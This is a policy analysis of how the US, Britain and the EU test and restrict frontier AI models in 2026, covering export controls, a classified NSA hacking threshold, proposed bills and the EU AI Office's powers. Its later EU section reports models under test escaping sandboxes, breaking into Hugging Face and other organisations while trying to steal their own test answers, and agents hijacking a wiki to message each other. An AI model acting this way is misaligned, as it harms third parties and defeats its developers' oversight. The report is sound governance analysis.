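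The two cases show why a vague power is attractive. Congress wrote the export law without general-purpose AI models in mind, but its broad terms let Commerce respond to a new danger within days. However, other developers could not tell what would trigger the next letter. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could publish the technical characteristics that concern it, so that developers could check their models before launch. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process was set out in law, transparent and based on technical facts.

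Members of Congress from both parties questioned how the bureau worked. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat at Kessler's hearing, objected to making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation did not necessarily bring more national security. His position is reasonable when a danger is new and a rule could be out of date within months, but a published rule would have given the centre's measurements a defined purpose.

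### Why the testers had so little say

The centre's vague role is one possible explanation. Its task list makes it the industry's main contact for testing but does not mention decisions about releasing models. According to Gizmodo, some officials also thought the June executive order had given a new group work the centre was already doing. A rule that Commerce must get the centre's written assessment before restricting a model would have guaranteed that the centre was consulted.

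Yet there is no record of officials arguing that the task list barred the centre from advising on Fable 5, and Kessler told Congress that assessing models was the centre's job. Officials mostly agreed that the centre could test models but made the important decisions outside it, so its mandate on release decisions was more weak than vague.

Because the US centre had no founding law, officials could replace a director in four days, pause publications and plan to move senior staff to the White House without amending a statute or defending the changes in a vote. The lack of a founding law does not explain why they chose to make these changes. The UK institute has no founding law either, but it continued to publish evaluations of leading American models throughout 2026, evidently because British ministers chose not to stop it.

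Hostility towards Anthropic is the most plausible explanation for Burns's removal, since Transformer and others connect the two and Commerce gave no other reason. It might also help explain why Lutnick threatened Anthropic with penalties while OpenAI received a request. Just Security notes that the earlier "supply chain risk" label had led some people to speculate that the government was singling Anthropic out.

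Another, more innocent explanation for the different treatment is that Anthropic's models were already public and OpenAI's was not. Officials who feared an immediate attack had to remove access to Anthropic's models, but could ask OpenAI to delay its release. The NSA was using Mythos Preview at the time, so the government was not avoiding Anthropic's products altogether. A quarrel with Anthropic also can't explain the limits on GPT-5.6.

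Rivalry inside the administration fits the pause on publication better. According to Gizmodo's summary, the Journal described the executive order as a win for Bessent and Cairncross, and Cairncross helped impose the pause. By mid-June the two men were at odds because Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI. Security fears and the wish to control policy probably reinforced each other, since a classified process protects sensitive results and lets the people who run it decide who sees them.

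A founding law could have given the director a fixed term, which would have made it harder to remove Burns. It could also have required the centre to publish a version of each report once developers had fixed the flaws, which would have answered most of Budd's complaint. It could even have required the centre to study Chinese censorship, as Khanna would presumably have liked. But Lutnick could still have restricted Fable 5 under export law without consulting the centre, unless Congress had also required him to get the centre's assessment first.

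## US attempts to define a frontier model and who tests it

Congress has not decided which AI models count as frontier models or which agency should test them. In June 2026 President Trump left much of this decision to the National Security Agency (NSA), which applies a secret threshold for a model's hacking ability. In September six companies promised to have outside auditors check their safety controls, but they face no penalty for breaking the promise. Members of Congress have proposed five bills that would settle parts of the question, but none has passed, and even the strongest would leave officials to write the safety standards later.

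### Section 3, step by step

According to the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign Executive Order 14409 on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. The rejected draft gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, a period some in the industry wanted to cut to 14 days. The version Trump signed on 2 June allows up to 30. BGR's Sean Cooksey thought the two versions were otherwise practically the same.

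Section 3 of the signed order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with frontier models. It gave three departments 60 days to set up a testing process: the Treasury, the Defense Department through the NSA's director, and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA.

They had to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order contains no number or sample task to indicate that threshold. The NSA's director makes the determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, "as appropriate", others in the Defense Department.

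Even this step is slightly unclear. The sentence about the NSA director's "determination" follows a phrase about setting the threshold, so a strict reader could conclude that someone else applies the threshold to each model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) says the director does both, which is the more sensible reading because the order doesn't assign applying the threshold to anyone else.

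The departments also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The order does not define a trusted partner, but elsewhere it lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as organisations that might use covered models to defend themselves.

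Thirty days is the framework's maximum, so a developer that offered only one day would still comply, though that is too short even for light automated tests. The period ends when trusted partners get the model, so if the public release comes a month later, testers may in practice have longer to find a problem.

Section 3 of Trump's order ends with a clause ruling out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause limits only Section 3, and another part of the order preserves agencies' existing powers under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the commerce secretary used one of those powers, export control, against two of Anthropic's models.

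Collin Hogue-Spears of the software company Black Duck argues in SecureWorld's *Trump AI Executive Order Gives NSA Classified Role Over Frontier Models* that voluntary review is "the legal ceiling" on what a president can do without Congress. He sees no obvious basis in existing security laws for requiring companies to submit their models. He is probably right about submission, but the export controls showed that officials may be able to restrict a model even if they cannot demand to test it.

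### Where the standards agency fits

The order does not mention the US testing centre. It mentions NIST, the centre's parent agency, only once, where it has the commerce secretary give advice through NIST on designing the process. It requires the NSA's director to consult other officials about the threshold, but not NIST or the commerce secretary. According to BGR, the May draft would have had the departments consult NIST's director without involving the commerce secretary. The order makes the advice formally the secretary's, though this change may matter little in practice.

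The centre may matter more than the order's text suggests. Transformer reported in July that the centre was expected to play a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, which would make sense given its testing agreements with leading developers. However, other agencies could stop involving it without any change to the order.

The process is also narrower than the centre's task list, which includes biological and chemical risks, because the NSA's threshold concerns only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could teach a novice to grow a virus but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

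### What a developer can and cannot know

Suppose a small American company, Tern Labs, has trained a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws. Tern plans to give it to ten hospitals on 1 March 2027 and to the public in April.

Tern cannot tell on its own whether the model is covered. It can run publicly available hacking tests, but it does not know which abilities the NSA measures or what score meets the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that developers may not know in advance whether their models meet it. The public also cannot comment on the criteria, although it usually can when a federal agency sets a standard.

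Tern could ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, and Tern wants to take part, government testers could have access to the model as early as 30 January. The order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, but Tern would have to negotiate the details. The order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so if an official leaked the model's secrets, Tern would have to rely on a contract or some other law.

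The NSA might label Tern's model even if Tern does not ask. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, wrote on X that a company that refuses access can still be labeled, based on a benchmark "you can't see or contest". Breaking Defense (2026) also concludes that there is "no opting-out" of the NSA's assessments, and adds that the agency may not tell a developer the result. Both are right about the text. But the NSA would have trouble benchmarking an unreleased model that it could not use, so it would probably label a reluctant company's model only after release.

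The order contains no penalty for declining. Tern would lose its say in which partners the government favours for early access, and might face pressure from outside the order:

- Publicity: in June the White House publicly called on Meta to submit its models after OpenAI, Google and others had done so, according to Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*.
- Reputation: Ropes & Gray expects companies that stay out to face informal pressure as their competitors join.
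- Other laws: the Commerce Department could send Tern the kind of export control letter that it sent Anthropic, even though Anthropic had let the government test its models.

The third risk is the most serious, but joining the programme would not remove it. Tern would therefore have to guess how officials might react to its choice. A foreign developer would also have to explain to its own government why it gave an unreleased model to an American spy agency, a problem Ropes & Gray raises too.

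### Exact for the NSA, vague for everyone else

If the NSA's rule covered any model that completes 60 of 100 secret tasks, it would be exact enough for two analysts at the agency to apply it separately and get the same answer. It would still be vague to Tern's lawyers, who have only the phrase "advanced cyber capabilities". That phrase could cover a model that finds simple bugs, or only one that can take over a corporate network.

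This differs from the vagueness in the testing centre's task list. The centre's own staff have to guess what "demonstrable risks" means, and clearer wording would help them. The NSA's threshold may already be precise, in which case Tern needs it to be disclosed rather than redefined.

There is a good case for keeping the tests secret. Developers who knew the tasks and the threshold could train a model on the tasks or aim just below the threshold. Tasks based on the NSA's own work might also show foreign intelligence services which weaknesses the agency knows about or how it attacks computer systems. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that models that strengthen cyber defences can also make sophisticated attacks easier. A description of what a dangerous model can do might therefore help an attacker.

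These reasons justify hiding the tasks more than they justify giving developers no guidance. Officials could publish a threshold score on a well-known public hacking test and ask any developer whose model exceeds it to contact them. The threshold would be imprecise and need frequent updates, but Tern would know when to contact them.

Mingyan Liu, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, suggests a different remedy. Her main objection is that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody outside has the expertise and access to catch an error. She proposes that research centres with security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments, while federal agencies keep the final decision. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The research centres take no money from AI developers, but their independence would be limited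 because they depend on government contracts, often with the agencies they would be checking. Tern would still not know the threshold, but it could be more confident that somebody had checked the result.

### What came out of the 60 days

A few days before the 1 August deadline, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) listed open questions, including what counted as a frontier model and whether the reviews would really be voluntary.

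On 3 August a White House official said that the framework "was complete by the deadline". The White House would not say what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The Next Web reported that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified, and that the framework itself was unclassified but still not public. Protecting secret tests is therefore a weak excuse for withholding the framework, which presumably sets out procedures such as how to submit a model.

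Officials briefed companies at the White House on 4 August. According to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies attended. Accounts differ on how much the companies already knew. The Next Web reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, but people familiar with the plans told Semafor that those companies had yet to see the details (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Both could be true if the draft had changed. Forlini described the document at the meeting as a "current draft", which is harder to reconcile with the official's statement that it was complete.

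Secrecy is hardest on companies that were not at the meeting, because they have to decide whether to join a programme without knowing its terms. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that smaller labs were unhappy about this. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). On 10 September, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) confirmed that the White House had still not published it.

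The framework may have changed little for the largest developers, which were already showing models to the government. Google announced in July that officials had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Semafor reported that the framework would probably mirror these reviews. There is no public record of the NSA designating any model as covered, so outsiders cannot tell how many leading models meet the threshold.

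### The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities

On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page agreement. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with the US centre, was not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should set up:

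1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that does the same.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from the others and makes sure somebody fixes the problems.

The agreement covers more dangers than the NSA's benchmark, and unlike the executive order it applies to models during training as well as before release. But the companies do most of the checks themselves. They can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026). One company could therefore hire a more lenient evaluator than another, and customers might never find out. Neither Mascellino nor TechSpot describes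 any role for government testers.

The agreement sets no penalty for companies that break it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg described it as "a start". The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the agreement as a step towards self-regulation but thought that other questions about governing frontier AI remained unanswered.

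A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). On 3 December, its leaders and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of the agreement's goals (Political Wire, 2026, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*). Companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors. Standards for the controls and the board reviews follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

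Oddly, companies must hire auditors a month before they have to finish the standards that the auditors will presumably use. The companies and the task force have also not fully defined the "critical areas" that the controls must monitor, according to IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Semafor. An auditor hired in December might therefore start work without knowing whether to examine, say, a model's ability to deceive its developers.

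The administration may have become stricter about accidents. According to *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026), from the news aggregator AiSeek, it announced on 9 October that AI companies must report security incidents and fix the causes, but it did not specify penalties. A news aggregator's report is thin evidence for such a large change of policy. Even if the report is accurate, a duty to report incidents would not require anyone to test a model beforehand.

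### Five proposals in Congress

A statute could settle who tests models and would survive a change of president. In July, Transformer described two proposals. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write the existing centre into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Some lawmakers wanted more, but a House rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million and move the centre out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department.

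In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared three more proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Who would test models | What it would require | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | The existing centre | Nothing new of developers; a study of whether the centre needs more powers | A House committee considered it in June; not law |
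| Great American AI Act | Private auditors licensed by the centre | Developers must have an auditor but need not follow its recommendations | Draft; sponsors have tried to pass parts of it separately |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | Trahan's bill; Obernolte has not formally joined it |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Government approval before release | Bill by Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
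| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Models must meet government standards before internal or public use | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

The AI Security and Innovation Act would mainly make the centre more stable, because a president could no longer close it by instructing the commerce secretary to do so. Developers could still refuse a test, and staff might still have to guess what some of their tasks mean.

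The Great American AI Act would also make the centre more stable and give it enough money to hire many more people. It would only partly fix the centre's weakness. Tern Labs would have to pay for an audit, but it could release its model even if the auditor found that the model could shut down a power station.

The MONITOR Act deals with weak mandates most directly, because a developer that needs approval cannot decline the process. It would also make clear that a covered developer must wait for an answer, which the executive order leaves unclear. The revised FRONTIER Act would let the government block a model too, but the regulator's mandate could still be vague, because without binding safety standards a developer could have trouble predicting which results would lead to a block.

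The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most power. According to Hashim and colleagues, the centre could limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities, and could in effect ban fully automated AI research. The safety standards could also resolve the vagueness once officials had written them. But most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, while the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Until the standards were ready, developers would face a power much like the one behind the June export controls, although with a firmer legal basis.

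The centre also lacks the staff to put government evaluators inside companies. Placing three at each of the six companies that signed the September agreement would take 18 people, more than half of the centre's staff of roughly 30. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts avoid this problem by relying on independent organisations, but these may lack the classified information needed to judge some answers about weapons.

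Any of the three stronger proposals would still need a usable definition of the models it covers. Hashim and colleagues compare the proposals' powers but not their definitions. Tern could check whether its model was covered if the definition set a published threshold for training computation or for a score on a public test. With a phrase such as "advanced AI", Tern's lawyers would have to guess again, and this time the government could block the model if they guessed wrong.

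A law could also reduce the government's power. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft is much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than it is now. If that is correct, the bill would make the rules more stable but weaker.

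Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Trahan's revision has already replaced the original FRONTIER Act, which Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, thought could become the first comprehensive American framework for overseeing frontier AI. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Democrats take control of Congress that month, which may help Trahan and Schiff. But Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation, and he could veto whatever Congress passes.

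## The EU AI Office: legal powers and a dispute over their reach

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had the legal power to make developers hand over documents and open their models to its evaluators. British and American testers have to negotiate for this access. In serious cases, the Office can also take a model off the European market. These powers come from the EU's AI Act, so no single minister or president can withdraw them. By early December, however, the Office had mainly sent out questions, and there was no public record of it evaluating a frontier model itself. Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers a model that its developer is still testing. That question became urgent in summer 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems.

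### Which models the act covers

The act regulates general-purpose AI models. According to the law firm Steptoe, these models show "significant generality", can do a wide range of distinct tasks and can form part of many other products. Nobody can measure significant generality directly, so the Commission's guidelines set a computing threshold. According to a guide by SAIG, the Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if it can generate language, audio, images or video and its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers).

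Developers of all these models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from attackers.

Under the act, a systemic risk comes from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread widely and have a significant impact in the EU, for example through foreseeable harm to public health, safety or "the society as a whole". Almost any serious danger from a frontier model would fit. Legislators made the definition easier to apply by presuming that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, 100 times the figure for general-purpose models. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, estimates that 5 to 15 developers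 worldwide have models above this threshold.

A developer whose model reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, as the law firm WilmerHale (2025) explains. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds, including its test results, its training data and its reach in the European market. It can amend the threshold as the technology changes.

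A developer can count its own computation to know when to contact the Commission, but it can't tell when a model reaches the NSA's threshold for hacking ability, because that threshold is secret. A company that finds a way to train a dangerous model with less computation than the Commission's threshold can still fall under the rules. As a result, developers just below the threshold can't be sure whether the rules apply to them.

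The list of dangers is less settled. When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) named loss of control, offensive hacking, harmful manipulation, threats to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* lists four dangers from the Commission's guidance, omitting fundamental rights. A developer whose model treats job applicants unfairly might reasonably be unsure whether it has a systemic risk to report. Both lists include loss of control, which the US centre's task list does not mention.

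### What the Code of Practice adds

The act requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks but does not set out the steps. The code of practice for general-purpose AI describes one way to do it. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and Meta as the most prominent company that had not signed. Companies that do not sign can comply another way, but the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information.

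The code's safety chapter covers a model's whole life, including development before release. According to *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal analysis from the testing organisation Apollo Research, signatories promise to continue developing or using a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. They also agree to tell the AI Office how they have used a model to build or test other models, and to treat an ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. They must reassess the risks after a serious incident.

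These promises are more specific than the act, but signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk. The Office also cannot fine a company just for breaking the code. It would have to show that the company had broken the act, so the act's boundaries matter even for developers that have signed.

### The powers and their triggers

Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the AI Act contain the main powers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* adds the procedures for evaluations and fines.

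| Power | What triggers it | What the Commission can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (article 91) | It needs the information to check compliance; it does not have to suspect a breach | Demand technical documents, reports on the model and other records |
| Evaluate a model (article 92) | The information it has is not enough to judge compliance, or it is investigating a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its Scientific Panel | Test the model itself or appoint outside experts |
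| Require corrective measures (article 93) | The developer has to do more to comply, or an evaluation has raised serious concern about a systemic risk | Tell the developer to comply or to reduce the risk |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (article 93) | It considers this necessary and appropriate | Limit or end the model's availability in the EU |
| Take interim measures (implementing regulation) | There is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the act | Keep a model off the market before it opens a formal case |
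| Impose a fine (article 101) | The developer broke its duties intentionally or negligently, for instance by refusing information or access | Fine it up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The two limits on fines are equal at a turnover of €500 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined €15 million, which is 15% of its turnover. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

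The EU's rules on access go much further than the publicly known terms of the British and American agreements. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the developer's employees have. It can set a deadline and a minimum connection speed. It can also require the developer to switch off logs of the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for the company to learn the tests and train a model to pass them.

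These rules still use the word "appropriate", which Charnock and colleagues found very open to interpretation in the code of practice. Access must be appropriate to the aims of the evaluation, but the Commission decides what that means in a written decision, and the developer must comply or risk a fine. The developer must also remove constraints that would materially impede the evaluation. Although the regulation does not mention helpful-only models, a tester could reasonably use this rule to ask for one, particularly if the developer's staff already use it. A developer that offered only a public login would have a weak case for calling that access appropriate.

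Under article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission must evaluate a model before it can require the developer to reduce a systemic risk, unless it can show that the developer is breaking its duties. An office that evaluates few models will therefore have few chances to use this power. It can request information without skilled testers, but it needs them to justify some of its strongest demands.

The Office also prefers to start informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the first tool, and formal powers as a fallback when these talks are not enough. If a developer offers commitments during a formal dialogue about a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and end the matter. This could fix a danger faster than a long legal case, provided somebody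 checks whether the fix works.

Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. This extra time matters little for testing frontier models, because the leading models of late 2026 are all newer.

### Staff and outside experts

In June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Next Web reported a slightly lower figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. On 31 July, McNeil reported that the Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (*Brussels responds to explosion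 of AI risks with a new team*, 2026).

The figures may overlap, since 38 is close to the size of the existing unit. If all 38 were new and joined the safety unit, it would have almost 80 people. If not, it has about 40. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain that the Office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The safety unit would have about half that number by the higher count and a quarter by the lower.

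The UK institute has more than 100 technical staff and no law to enforce. The AI Office's unit has to test models, but it also has to meet with companies, read their documents and prepare cases that can survive a court challenge. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned the Commission that the Office's resources were not growing in line with its tasks.

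Outside experts could make up some of the difference. The Scientific Panel has 60 members, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and specialists in evaluation, hacking and risk assessment. They can alert the Office to systemic risks and advise it on how to classify and test models. The Commission can also appoint panel members directly to carry out an evaluation, without first advertising for experts. But according to the Commission's page on the panel, members serve in a personal capacity for two years at a time, and most work in academia. The panel therefore does not give the Office 60 extra full-time testers.

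The Commission also has to consider whether an outside evaluator is independent of the developer. It looks at shared ownership, staff and resources, and at the evaluator's contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. The precaution is sensible, but people learn to test frontier models largely by working with the companies that make them. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even thinner than the Office's own staff. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, so the Commission will probably have to accept some past ties or train more people itself.

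The panel started late. According to MLex, in August 2025 the Commission was relying on the panel's alerts to investigate possible violations during the year before its own powers began. Applications to join the panel closed that September, but the Commission did not appoint members until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). This meant no panel existed to send alerts for the first ten of those 12 months. Unclear wording did not cause the delay, since the panel's purpose was well understood.

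### Access to Mythos and the missing evaluations

Before August 2026, the AI Office had to ask for access to models, as the UK institute still does. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the EU sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before Anthropic agreed in June. British testers had already examined Mythos Preview that spring.

The June offer may not have solved the AI Office's access problem. Pisonero Hernández reports that Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which supports the Commission's cybersecurity staff but is a separate body. At the end of July, The Next Web reported that the AI Office and its external evaluators had struggled in recent months to get access to several frontier models, including Mythos. The Commission has promised a blueprint for access as part of a plan on AI and cybersecurity.

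The Office had no power to compel access at the time, so these difficulties came from a weak mandate rather than a vague one. Virkkunen told Parliament that access would become mandatory "where necessary" once the powers took effect. Anthropic knew those powers were only months away, but that alone did not persuade it to treat the EU as it treated Britain. Britain's larger technical team and earlier relationship with Anthropic may have mattered more.

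No public report yet describes the Office itself evaluating a frontier model under article 92. It may have run tests privately, or examined models that anyone can use. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra a month after the powers began, and the published government test results for that model came from Britain. In its first four months with full powers, the Office published nothing comparable to the UK institute's reports on hacking or the US centre's reports on Chinese models.

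### The first enforcement test

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that models it was testing had escaped their sandbox and broken into part of Hugging Face's working systems. The models carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). They were trying to steal the answers to their own test. Ten days later, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during testing.

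Both disclosures came just before the AI Office's powers began. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the act, complained about how the Hugging Face breach came to light: "we learned of it from a corporate blog". The duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year by then, but the Office could not yet enforce it.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 developers received them, and those whose models posed systemic risks got extra questions about their additional duties. The requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One security question was whether developers ran their models in environments that the models could not break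 out of, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

The Commission's public statements became sharper in September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told developers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents. A week later, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test.

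In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily given the Office documents, but it found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about models that had escaped their developers' control. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could begin that month or in January. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected EU-based organisations. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted a Commission spokesperson's reply that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

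OpenAI's record on reporting incidents is mixed. It notified the EU under the AI Act of the Hugging Face breach, according to a report linked in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also filed a report about agents that had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to message each other. The Commission would not say when it received that report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But OpenAI did not file a required report on an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission has acknowledged this omission.

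### Does the act cover a model under test?

Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. The definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. On the narrow reading, a developer has no duties under the act while testing an unreleased model.

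In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), the lawyer Zhang Ying argues that the legislators had finished products in mind, so the definitions fit badly when the danger comes from a model in a laboratory. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach probably falls outside the act's reporting rules because the model was unreleased and the test was internal. That would leave a large gap, since developers run their most demanding tests before release.

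The Commission interprets the act more broadly. It told Soares that developers' duties to assess and reduce systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Article 55 supports this reading because it covers risks that may come from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use. Developers must also tell the Commission once they know that a model in development will be among the most advanced. This may be months before release, and the requirement would have no purpose if the act covered nothing before then.

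Between testing and release, companies often use a new model internally, for example to write code or help build the next model. Pistillo argues that the act could cover such a model unless the company developed and used it solely for scientific research, which article 2(6) exempts. Pistillo thinks the act probably does not cover testing before any internal use. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that unreleased models are exempt.

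The answer therefore depends on the model's status at the time.

| Status of the model | Narrow reading | Wide reading |
|---|---|---|
| Under test before any use or release | Exempt | Systemic risk duties apply from the start of the main training run, according to the Commission; probably exempt, according to Pistillo |
| At work inside the company, but unreleased | Exempt | Covered, unless the company made and uses it only for scientific research |
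| Already on the EU market and under test again | Covered | Covered |

The Hugging Face breach involved models in more than one of these positions. OpenAI's technical report gave the broadest confirmed role to an "internal-only research model", as Andrš notes. The name suggests that a research exemption might apply, although a company that used the model for everyday commercial work would have trouble claiming that science was its only purpose. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance points out. Article 2(8) exempts testing before release, so it would help OpenAI little with Sol. The Commission may be able to build at least part of a case on Sol without settling what the exemption means.

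The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions", which the act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. The Commission could argue that a test is no longer a laboratory exercise when an agent attacks a real company, but the definition fits a planned trial with, say, hospital patients much better than an accident.

Another argument relies on a recital in the act, which helps courts interpret the act but creates no duties of its own. According to SAIG, the recital excludes models used for purely internal processes that have no consequences for third parties. Hugging Face was a third party and was affected, so on this argument the exclusion would not apply. But a company needs to know its duties before it starts a test, and here they would depend on whether something went wrong.

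The wide reading has a similar problem with timing. If the duties apply only to models that eventually reach the market, a developer could have an accident in March and not know until September whether it should have filed a report "without undue delay". The Commission's reading avoids this by starting the duties with the main training run. It is more practical, but it gives article 2(8) a narrower effect than its plain words suggest, and a court might reject it for that reason.

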